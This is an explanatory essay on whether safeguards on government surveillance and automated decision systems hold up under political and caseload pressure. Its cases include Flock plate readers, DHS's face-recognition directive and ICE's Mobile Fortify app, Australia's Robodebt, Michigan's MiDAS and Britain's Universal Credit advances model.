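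Plate-reader logs are limited too, because they show the reason an officer typed, which may not be the real one. Until recently, many officers seem to have typed freely. Techdirt reported EFF's finding that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people in searches between June 2024 and October 2025, often without mentioning a crime. Officers who now know that journalists read the logs can type "investigation" instead. If searches marked "ICE" become rarer, officers may be following the rule or just hiding that they break it.

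The counts in the table are minimums because outsiders see only part of the record. Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects released logs, says that few governments provide easy access to them and that the copies it obtains are often redacted.

Federal agents can also learn where a car is without anyone searching for it. Many departments let Flock's cameras check passing plates against vehicle lists, known as hotlists, from the FBI's national crime database. In June 2026 EFF reported that one such list, used by agencies across the country, targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. A match triggers an alert automatically, so an auditor who counts only searches would miss it. In *Flock's nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny*, Kimery (2026) reported that Senate testimony and new cases of misuse raised further questions about the network's oversight that autumn.

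### The agencies' case for sharing

Police have good reasons to share access to their cameras. Stolen cars and kidnappers cross city limits, and a detective who can search only one town's cameras can't track them beyond it. Kirkpatrick's examples from New Orleans were an attack and a mass escape, cases in which few residents would want officers to wait for paperwork. Agencies also say that improper searches are very rare. San Francisco's 299 were 0.005% of all searches of its network in that period, which implies about six million in total.

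That percentage does not measure how well the rule worked, because nearly all of the six million searches were ones that nobody had forbidden. To measure compliance, an auditor would need to know how many times federal or out-of-state agencies asked the centre for a search and how many times its staff refused. The published results give only the number of breaches. If the agencies made 299 requests, 299 breaches would mean the rule failed every time, but if they made 10,000, the staff nearly always followed it. The results also do not show that the other searches were proper. Techdirt objected that an audit looking for searches on behalf of outside agencies would not catch an officer tracking a former partner.

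Flock's national setting also puts pressure on departments that would rather not share their data, because a department can search other agencies' cameras only if it opens its own to them. A chief who turns the setting off to comply with a state law or keep a promise to residents gives up a tool that detectives may use every day. Officers notice the loss at once, but a driver whose movements reach ICE through another town's search may never find out.

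Some cities have decided they cannot rely on the controls. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, told NPR that she was "very dissatisfied" with a company that kept making mistakes and putting local data at risk. She and others there worried that federal immigration agents might be using the city's data. Techdirt reported that by July 2026 dozens of American cities were trying to get rid of their Flock cameras. San Francisco kept its cameras and removed one agency's access, which it could do because its own audit had identified the account that ran the searches.

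## Do border agencies' rules survive a change in political priorities?

San Francisco's police could repair their plate-reader rule by closing one account, because the department still wanted to keep the rule. But an election can put a border agency under leaders who want the opposite of what its rule writers wanted. The clearest test is the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It includes ICE, which arrests and deports people inside the country, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks people and goods at the borders. In 2023 DHS wrote detailed limits on its own use of face recognition. Sixteen months later, a new president who had promised mass deportations took office.

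### What Directive 026-11 required

DHS Directive 026-11, issued on 11 September 2023, applied to every use of face recognition in the department. The law firm Perkins Coie summarized its main requirements, four of which matter most here.

- Testing: DHS had to test its systems for bias against national standards, review those already in use and keep testing them.
- Opt-outs: US citizens could refuse face recognition in certain uses outside law enforcement.
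- No action on a match alone: staff could not use a match as the only basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement.
- No mass monitoring: staff could not target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or use the technology for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring".

The mention of civil enforcement was important because deportation is a civil matter in American law, and a rule that covered only criminal arrests would have missed most of ICE's work.

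The Directive also required DHS to report on its systems, and it published the report in January 2025. The report covered eight priority uses, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. CBP's systems identified travellers at ports of entry with 99% accuracy, and its face matching succeeded at least 97% of the time in every demographic group, according to ID Tech's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025). A touchless airport security lane did less well, detecting faces in 88% to 97% of cases. People over 61 took longer to process.

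The Directive therefore led DHS to publish figures that outsiders could check against its promises. Most of these figures covered travellers who stop and face a camera. They measured how well the software worked, so they could not show whether investigators elsewhere in the department followed the ban on acting on a match alone.

### The Directive disappears

DHS took the Directive off its website between 14 and 19 February 2025, about a month after President Trump took office. The dates come from archived web pages cited in EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three women who had observed immigration agents at work. EPIC says the Directive's address now leads to a "page not found" message. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* describes a page marked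 "archived content". Both may be right if EPIC checked the document's own address and the Tracking Project checked the page that introduced it.

About a week later DHS also archived its 2016 privacy policy for mobile apps. Under that policy, an app could collect personal information only if a DHS mission directly required it, and staff had to justify the collection in writing. DHS now labels the policy as outdated and says it "may not reflect current policy".

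The department has never clearly explained the Directive's legal status. According to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*, a spokesperson described such removals as website maintenance and said, "They do not represent a change in policy." In May 2025 staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that DHS had not told them whether the Directive still applied. EPIC (2025) and 24 other groups asked the department's chief privacy officer the same question that November. By July 2026 EPIC was alleging in court that DHS had rescinded the Directive. The technology magazine WIRED reviewed records that support this claim, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

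If DHS withdrew the Directive, it loosened its rules without announcing the change. If the spokesperson was right, the Directive still bound ICE, and any officer who acted on a match alone was ignoring it.

The removal fits poorly with the explanation that agencies loosen rules because they have learned something. DHS's newest published evidence was a month old and covered airports, ports and specialist investigations. Nothing in it supported dropping the limits on street use. The department offered no other evidence and published no replacement rules.

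### How ICE got approval for Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets an immigration officer photograph a stranger and identify them. ICE and CBP approved it in five steps.

1. On 20 January 2025 the president signed an order to step up immigration enforcement. Officials later cited it as a reason for the app.
2. CBP developed the app, drawing on systems it already used to check travellers, and made it available to ICE.
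3. Privacy officers from the two agencies completed a privacy threshold analysis, a short review that decides whether a new system needs a fuller one. They found that the app was "privacy sensitive" and required two further documents: a privacy impact assessment, and a public notice of the kind the Privacy Act demands when an agency keeps searchable files on people.
4. They then decided that documents written for older systems were enough. ICE relied on a May 2019 assessment of its enforcement database, so it did not publish one for the app.
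5. ICE told its deportation officers to start using it. A leaked email, which 404 Media reported in June 2025, told them to "identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

The fourth step is the weak one. As EPIC pointed out, the 2019 assessment covered people ICE was already investigating or trying to deport, and the agency used biometrics to confirm their identities. The email told officers to scan people they knew nothing about. An agency can sensibly reuse an assessment when a new tool does the same job with the same data, since a new assessment would repeat the old analysis. Here some of the data came from existing systems, but the tool would be used on different people.

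Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* dates the threshold analysis to February 2025, while EPIC cites a version dated 12 May. On either date, the approval came close to the weeks when DHS removed the Directive and archived the app policy. According to WIRED, DHS had also dismantled its central privacy reviews before the approval. The privacy officers acknowledged in writing that officers using the app might photograph citizens and that nobody would have a chance to refuse. They had to complete the form, but nothing in it stopped the app from going ahead.

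After officers had begun using the app, DHS's public list of its AI systems still showed four other safeguards as unfinished: an impact assessment, an independent review, continuing monitoring and an appeal process.

### On the street

An officer photographs a person's face with the phone, and the app sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, the system used for the airport checks. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers and search the department's fingerprint database. A match can show a name, a date of birth, family relationships, possible citizenship and whether the person may have overstayed a visa.

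404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* showed that the officer need not warn the person or ask permission. CBP keeps each photograph from a street scan and its location for 15 years, even if the photograph matched nobody or shows a US citizen. By contrast, the January 2025 report contained a promise to delete citizens' airport photographs within 12 hours.

The accuracy figures from the airports do not apply to street use either. At a departure gate, the system compares each traveller with photographs of the people booked on the flight. Mobile Fortify draws on more than 200 million images. As an invented example, if software wrongly matched two strangers once in every million comparisons, a person who was not on a list of 300 passengers would get a false match about 0.03% of the time. Against 200 million photographs, the same person would get about 200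 false matches. A higher threshold would remove many of these but cause more missed matches, especially in photographs taken outdoors of someone who may be turning away.

Officers therefore need a second source of evidence, which the Directive required before they acted. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, says ICE officials described a match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status that could outweigh a birth certificate. This is a political opponent's account, and ICE has not published such a policy. If the account is accurate, ICE treats the result with less caution than the agency that built the app. At airports, CBP checks identity documents when a match is in doubt.

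EPIC's letter also cites a case from spring 2025 in which ICE wrongly identified a US citizen as deportable, based on "biometric confirmation of his identity". The case became public before the first reports on the app, and the letter does not name the tool ICE used.

ICE had used Mobile Fortify in the field 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED. Illinois gave a figure of more than 100,000 in a lawsuit the month before. These figures don't count the people scanned, the citizens among them or the wrong matches, so they can't show how often the app misled officers. In *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors*, Rivera, Markoff and colleagues (2026) reported on footage of Border Patrol agents using the technology on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois.

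The strongest evidence on the ban on monitoring comes from the department itself. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a congressional hearing that DHS had used face recognition on protesters and found that some people at protests in Oregon were also outside a detention centre in Newark, New Jersey. The Directive forbade targeting anyone "solely" for exercising constitutional rights, so the department could answer that it was looking for people who obstruct its officers. In an April 2026 letter to a member of Congress, ICE's acting director wrote that agents had collected information on people who might have interfered with operations, and that officers also record details of people they neither arrest nor detain. That practice would be hard to reconcile with a ban on indiscriminate monitoring, if the ban still applied.

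Nicole Cleland, one of EPIC's fellow plaintiffs, says that in January 2026 she followed cars she believed were carrying immigration agents through a Minneapolis suburb, keeping a safe distance. She says a Border Patrol agent walked up to her car, addressed her by name and told her he had "facial recognition". Three days later DHS cancelled her membership of a programme that speeds trusted travellers through airports. The notice gave no reason, and no court has yet tested her account. The encounter could have led to the cancellation, because CBP stores the app's photographs in the Automated Targeting System, which it also uses to vet trusted travellers. Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from a similar case in Maine show how ICE's files on individuals can reach CBP's screening.

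### Handing the app to local police

In 2026 reporters found a privacy document on ICE's website for a second app, the ICE Task Force Module, which may be a version of Mobile Fortify. The app is for local officers who enforce immigration law on ICE's behalf during their ordinary duties. Anderson put the number of agencies in that scheme at about 1,300. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* counted more than 1,300 agreements, covering several kinds of cooperation, across more than 1,100 agencies.

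The approval followed the same course as before. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, and ICE's privacy office approved it the next day while still listing the project as in development. The office noted that the project required a privacy impact assessment and a public notice, but it relied on those written for other systems and marked the analysis "sufficient currently" for three years. CBP will again keep every photograph for 15 years.

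The local officer gets much less information than a federal agent does. The app compares the face with more than 250 million records and returns a text message with an instruction either not to detain or arrest the person, or to contact ICE with a reference code. If that is all the officer sees, he or she has no photo to compare with the person and cannot judge whether the match looks right. ICE staff may be able to check the match once the officer calls, while the person waits.

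This is hard to reconcile with a set of best practices in which the Department of Justice and DHS had recommended that the same local police forces use a face match "only as an investigative lead". The app instead determines the next step during the encounter.

It is still unclear whether officers need a reason to stop someone before scanning them, how their employers will audit the results, and how a person could challenge an incorrect result. CBP had released another face recognition app for local police, Mobile Identify, in November 2025.

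### The department's defence, and the courts

DHS told Anderson that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". On another occasion it refused to confirm or deny what tools its officers have. A fuller defence would be that immigration officers have to know whom they are dealing with, and people without papers may give a false name. With a quick scan, officers could let a citizen or lawful resident go within a minute instead of keeping them in a holding room, possibly for hours. That benefit depends on officers accepting other proof when the app is wrong.

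Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in January 2026 over a large enforcement operation in the Chicago area. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the operation's face scans, street questioning, warrantless arrests and use of riot control weapons. Illinois called the photographs that DHS keeps a de facto biometric registry, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* shows that the government asked Judge Sara Ellis to dismiss the case in March and that she heard argument in September.

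A federal judge dismissed the Illinois and Chicago lawsuit in a ruling reported on 1 December, more than ten months after Illinois sued. She found that the state and city had sued too late and had not established standing, meaning a harm of their own that the court could remedy, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026). She therefore did not decide whether the scans are lawful. She gave the state and city until 1 February to file again and said she did not condone the administration's actions, according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head* (2026).

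EPIC's case, filed in California in July 2026, rests mainly on the Privacy Act and the First Amendment. The Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, except for authorised law enforcement. EPIC uses the lost Directive mostly as evidence that DHS once accepted limits. An internal directive gives ordinary people little to enforce, because the agency that wrote it can usually withdraw it.

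The oversight board that asked about the Directive has also lost most of its members. In September 2025 nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE demanding that it stop using Mobile Fortify. By late 2026 federal officers still had the app, and the department had published no successor to the Directive. It was also planning a single system for searching faces, fingerprints and irises across its agencies, which WIRED reported would support watchlists, detention and deportation.

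### The software that stopped recommending release

Something similar happened at ICE during the first Trump administration, when the agency loosened a rule by changing software. In 2013 ICE began using a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. After an arrest, officers entered facts such as the person's criminal record and family ties. The program rated how dangerous the person was and how likely to abscond, then recommended detention or release or passed the case to a supervisor. Officers could overrule it.

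In 2015 the department's inspector general found that the tool was time-consuming and did not help officers decide whom to release. That finding could have justified improving or dropping the tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had instead removed the tool's option to recommend release in 2017, after the president ordered wider use of detention. The tool could then only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor.

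The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained ICE records for the agency's New York office and compared the periods before and after the change, looking only at people the program had rated low risk.

| Period | Low-risk people released, New York office |
|---|---|
| 2013 to June 2017 | about 47% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | about 3% |

A rise in dangerous arrests cannot easily explain the fall in releases, because everyone in the comparison had a low risk rating. The software alone cannot explain it either, since supervisors could still release anyone the law allowed them to. The most likely explanation is that managers wanted more people in detention and the new settings made that easier. Before 2017, an officer who detained a low-risk person sometimes had to overrule a recorded recommendation to release them, which the new settings removed. Human review continued throughout, but the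 reviewers worked for managers who had already decided they wanted more people detained.

In February 2020 the civil liberties union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender's office, filed *Velesaca v. Decker* on behalf of José Velesaca and others in detention. Later that year Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal court in Manhattan, found that the New York office had probably adopted a policy of refusing release to almost everyone. He issued a preliminary injunction against the policy and required the office to decide each person's detention individually.

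The detainees were in a stronger position than Illinois. They clearly had standing to challenge their own detention, and the release figures let the judge compare releases before and after the change. Immigration regulations already required officers to consider each person individually, so the judge did not have to treat ICE's own software as a binding rule. His injunction applied to the New York office, where the figures show that the practice had lasted more than two years by the time the lawyers sued.

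### A warning inside the Dutch foreign ministry

An agency can set its safeguards aside without a change of government. The Dutch foreign ministry has profiled applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, as the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed in April 2023. A program scored applicants on factors that included nationality, gender and age. Staff examined those with high scores more closely, so honest applicants among them could wait longer and have to prove more.

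In 2022 the ministry's data protection officer advised it to stop the profiling immediately, to prevent discrimination. The ministry disagreed and was still using the system when the reporters published their findings. It argued that an employee decided each application, but the score determined who faced the harder examination.

European law requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss one for doing the job. The officer can therefore give unwelcome advice safely, but has no power to enforce it. The ministry had strong reasons to resist, because profiling let its staff concentrate on a small part of a large caseload and served a long-standing policy of refusing people who might overstay. The American privacy officers who approved Mobile Fortify were in a weaker position, but in both cases officials recorded the problem and the agency carried on.

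### The airport opt-out

One American rule did outlast the change of government. US citizens can still opt out of face recognition when they leave the country, a limit that the Directive had also contained. DHS kept it during a large expansion of face recognition. In October 2025 the department published a regulation that lets CBP photograph all non-citizens as they leave, to catch false documents and expired visas. CBP had tested the exit checks at 57 airports and plans to extend them to every air, sea and land port, according to Nextgov's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025).

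| | At an airport | In a street scan by ICE |
|---|---|---|
| Can a US citizen refuse? | Yes | No |
| How long does DHS keep a citizen's photograph? | 12 hours, as reported in January 2025 | 15 years |
| What happens if a match is in doubt? | CBP checks identity documents | ICE officials called a match "definitive", Thompson says |

The opt-out was easy to keep. A citizen who refuses the camera shows a passport to an officer instead, which takes a little longer but prevents no deportations. ICE officers in the street do not know who is a citizen until they have checked, so a right to refuse there would also let the people they are looking for refuse. The Directive reflected this difference by promising an opt-out only for uses outside law enforcement.

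The opt-out may also have lasted because DHS repeated it in a published regulation. Regulations attract public comment and legal challenge, so officials would find one harder to drop quietly than a document on a website. Travellers still have to know that they can refuse, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that CBP's notices about face recognition were sometimes missing or out of date.

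## Does human review survive mass caseloads in welfare agencies?

When a US citizen refuses the airport camera, it takes a little of one officer's time, but a welfare agency that promises a human check on every case takes on far more work. Staff must read each file, question the claimant and perhaps write to an employer, and there may be hundreds of thousands of files. Governments buy software for these checks partly to save that labour. Agencies in Australia, Michigan, Britain and Amsterdam have used software to pick out benefit claims that looked wrong, and each gave its staff a different role in deciding what happened next.

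### Australia's check with employers

In Australia, the Department of Social Services set benefits policy, while the Department of Human Services paid claimants and recovered overpayments. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. For decades Human Services compared the earnings claimants reported with the yearly figures employers gave the tax office. A gap between the two did not prove an overpayment, because the yearly figure did not show when the person had earned the money.

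A gap therefore only prompted a review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not explain the gap, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest gaps and the highest risk, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

If staff still could not find the fortnightly figures, they could divide the yearly income evenly across the fortnights, a method known as averaging. In a June 2014 minute, a Human Services manager noted that department policy allowed this only as a "last resort". The minute appears in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people involved in the scheme. The department had set this rule itself, but the rule rested on a law that tied benefits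 to actual fortnightly income. The manager suggested using the government's deregulation drive to get the policy changed.

In November 2014 Australia's Department of Human Services had 260,000 claimants with mismatched income figures from one year alone, and enough staff to review about 30,000 a year. It also had 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken 29 years to clear at that rate. To deal with this caseload, officials proposed to calculate debts automatically, without asking employers for confirmation. A senior manager expected savings of close to A$1 billion over four years.

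The result was the scheme that Australians call Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019.

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt's online system |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year | About 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |
| Who had to establish the fortnightly income | Staff, by asking the claimant and then the employer | The claimant, sometimes for work five years earlier |
| When averaging applied | In limited circumstances, often with the claimant's agreement | Whenever the claimant gave no other figures that the department accepted |
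| Who worked out the debt | A compliance officer | Software |

### One claimant's debt

Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Anna, an invented claimant, earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claims nothing. She then loses her job, and for the next 13 fortnights she receives A$600 a fortnight in benefit and truthfully reports no income. Under a simplified set of benefit rules, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

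1. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole year as the period of work.
2. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000 for each.
3. In each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefit, it compares that A$1,000 with the zero she reported.
4. An income of A$1,000 is A$900 over the limit, so she should have lost A$450 of her benefit each time.
5. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435.

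Anna owes nothing. An officer following the old procedure would have written to the employer, learned that she left in December and closed the file. Under Robodebt she had to prove herself that she owed nothing, although the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. If she had worked all year at A$1,000 a fortnight and hidden the income, the same calculation would have been correct. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so no software could tell them apart without more information.

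In late 2014, before the scheme began, staff analysed the matched records and found that averaging increased debts by 13%.

### Who knew

In July 2014 a Human Services lawyer raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts, and the legal team suggested that letters mention a possible debt without stating an amount. The manager behind the scheme wrote to a colleague that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In November a policy official at Social Services concluded that averaging did "not accord with legislation", and the department's lawyers gave a more cautious version of the same advice in December. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, nobody at Social Services thought it worth telling Human Services about this advice before the Christmas break.

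By February 2015 Human Services knew that the plan would need a change in the law, and its officials told ministers so. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the departments should work on one. Less than two weeks later, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal in which they left out income averaging and said that no legislation was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. Officials had loosened the rule that averaging was a last resort while telling cabinet that the way they assessed income would stay the same.

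The May budget included A$1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from the package that contained the Robodebt scheme. In the pilots that Human Services ran afterwards, only about 40% of the people it contacted responded. If the same happened at full scale, 60% of reviews would end in debts based on averaged income, which were probably wrong. The Royal Commission called this result alarming, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The commission found that managers had focused on the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and had put staff under intense pressure to deliver both.

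By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had reviewed, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), a legal blog that reprints the Commission's overview. That month a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence the claimant or employer had already supplied. An official statement dismissed her claims, but Human Services had accepted that a manual check was needed.

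Manual checks could not fix the scheme while averaging remained the accepted method. A check of the arithmetic in Anna's debt would have found no mistake. In 2017 a Social Services lawyer advised that the department could still rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a claimant had been given a chance to provide figures and had not done so. Staff had once asked the employer before averaging income. Now the department could average the income of a claimant who had missed a letter sent to an old address, without any staff member making inquiries.

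Outside checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the scheme in January 2017. Social Services first gave him only the favourable new legal advice. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials gave it to him but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. In April he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics from then on.

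An administrative tribunal also cancelled individual debts on the ground that averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the departments never had it finalised. The government stopped basing debts solely on averaging in November 2019. By then the Solicitor-General had advised that such debts were unsound, and a Federal Court case was about to end in a declaration against the government.

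The Royal Commission traced Robodebt to a demand for savings and to officials who hid the scheme's legal weakness. It found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated and notified debts, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). The scheme did not deliver the promised savings. So many people needed help with the online system that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff.

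In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. A general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff who were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence against the two officials.

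In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in Robodebt debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The minister responsible promised a law to exempt the payments from tax, and the money is due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

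The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a legal framework under which agencies would offer a clear route of appeal, explain their systems in plain language and release their business rules for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, but did not recommend that a person check every one. An expert who had seen Robodebt's business rules could have spotted the income averaging without reviewing individual cases.

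### Fraud findings in Michigan, with and without a person

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) without a human check. The system decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether they had committed fraud. The state's finances help explain the choice. After the 2008 crisis, Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3%, the state cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

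Government Technology reported that Michigan's software ruled on fraud without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and reopened cases as old as 2007. People it accused faced a penalty of four times the amount in dispute, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the agency's contingent fund, which consisted mostly of such fines, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. Lawmakers voted to use $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Australia's automated debts were supposed to produce savings, but Michigan's brought in cash, so the agency had even less financial reason to look for its own mistakes.

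Lawyers noticed the problem first, when appeals rose sharply. The state then reviewed some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system had flagged and found that 93% of the findings it checked were wrong, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. A fuller review concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, according to a paper held by the Maryland General Assembly. Of another 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part, 44% were wrong.

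The gap between 85% and 44% could mean several things, although it seems to show that human review removed about half the errors. A reviewer who rejects a false accusation takes it off the list of findings, so the error rate among the remaining findings depends on how many of the original flags were wrong and how many of those the reviewer cleared. For 1,000 people flagged by the software, the table shows how many innocent people reviewers must clear for 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, assuming they uphold every true case.

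| Innocent people among 1,000 flagged | Innocent people cleared | Innocent people still accused | Share of the innocent cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 732 | 118 | 86% |
| 700 | 464 | 236 | 66% |
| 500 | 107 | 393 | 21% |

If the cases that staff handled were wrong as often as the ones the software decided alone, the first row applies and the reviewers did well, though they still left 118 innocent people on a list of 268 because the software had sent them so many. If staff got cases with fewer false accusations, perhaps because those claimants had replied to the agency's questions, the third row may be nearer the truth, which would mean the reviewers approved most of the false accusations they saw. "Some part" also did not have to mean that an employee weighed the evidence.

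Either way, an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud. This fits Ben Green's argument that human oversight can make a tool seem legitimate when the agency should not have adopted it. A careful reviewer could reduce the damage from MiDAS but could not make its flags a sound basis for penalties.

The agency introduced a human check only when outsiders were examining it. In the autumn of 2015, during the state auditor general's inquiry, it said that employees would start to double-check the software's findings. When the audit came out the following April, the auditors still wanted the agency to give the people it accused better explanations, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency tightened its rule after nearly two years of harm, and the people affected then waited almost nine years for a settlement.

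Covid-19 put the new check under much greater strain. Between January 2020 and December 2022 the agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after manual review. It also recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS, according to state auditor findings reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market think tank's news service. About 800,000 investigations were still open, and the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them.

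So the agency kept its promise of human review for referrals, but the pressure delayed claims in the larger group. Many of the unpaid claims may have been fraudulent, as pandemic benefits attracted organised fraud in several American states. But the promise that a person would eventually read the file did not help honest claimants while they waited. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency has since awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

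### Britain's advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept its caseworkers in the process, but outsiders have struggled to find out what they contribute. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first regular payment. According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning model scores these requests for fraud risk before the department pays. Staff investigate the requests that the model refers to them. The department says that a caseworker, not the model, makes the decision.

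The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly 5,600 every working day. Staff could not investigate them all before paying. The model therefore determines which requests get a closer look, and caseworkers judge a request only after that.

Investigation burdens applicants even when it clears them. If a model refers 200 of 10,000 honest applicants from one group and 400 of 10,000 from another, perfect reviewers would clear all 600. Members of the second group would still be twice as likely to wait for money they need for food or rent. Human review can prevent wrong refusals, but it cannot prevent these unequal delays because it starts only after the model has referred people.

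For years the public could not tell whether the model treated groups unequally. The department had refused freedom of information requests for details before a National Audit Office report confirmed in July 2022 that it was using machine learning on Universal Credit. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, describes this as the first confirmation. A minister later declined to publish the results of the trials, arguing in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* that fraudsters could exploit them. That argument has some force for the details of what triggers a referral, but it is weaker for a table showing how often the model refers older and younger claimants.

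Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to report every year on how its data tools affected vulnerable claimants and groups that equality law protects. In its annual report, the department said the results of a fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns, but it did not give those results. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* called this "weak compliance".

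The charity then obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the department's own analysts had found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Such disparities are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not be large, and some could reflect real differences in fraud between groups. Even so, officials had told Parliament that the results were reassuring while withholding the findings that might have raised concern.

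The committee concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the department promised in reply to publish its bias analysis. In July 2025, Big Brother Watch complained in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department had gone to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, and that analyses of several other pilot tools had also found disparities.

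DWP has since published a fairness assessment for 2024–25, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In it, officials consider the statistical results, the scale of fraud, the effect on how quickly claimants get their money and the safeguards around the model to assess whether keeping it is "reasonable and proportionate". The department has therefore tightened its reporting practice, under pressure from auditors, MPs and campaigners over several years.

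Its promise about human decisions is harder to judge. These disclosures don't suggest that caseworkers have stopped deciding. To find out whether they decide well, an auditor could mix a random sample of requests in with the model's referrals, without telling caseworkers which were which. If caseworkers doubted nearly all of the model's referrals but few of the random requests, they would be using evidence of their own. If they were equally suspicious of both, the referral itself would be causing the suspicion.

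### Amsterdam stops its pilot

From 2021 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a welfare fraud model that was meant to be fair. It scored applications for social assistance on 15 pieces of information and marked some for further investigation. In its entry on the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city set the condition that an employee of its benefits enforcement service would check each marked application. The city also had to test the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. It would decide whether the new method was better for residents only after the pilot ended.

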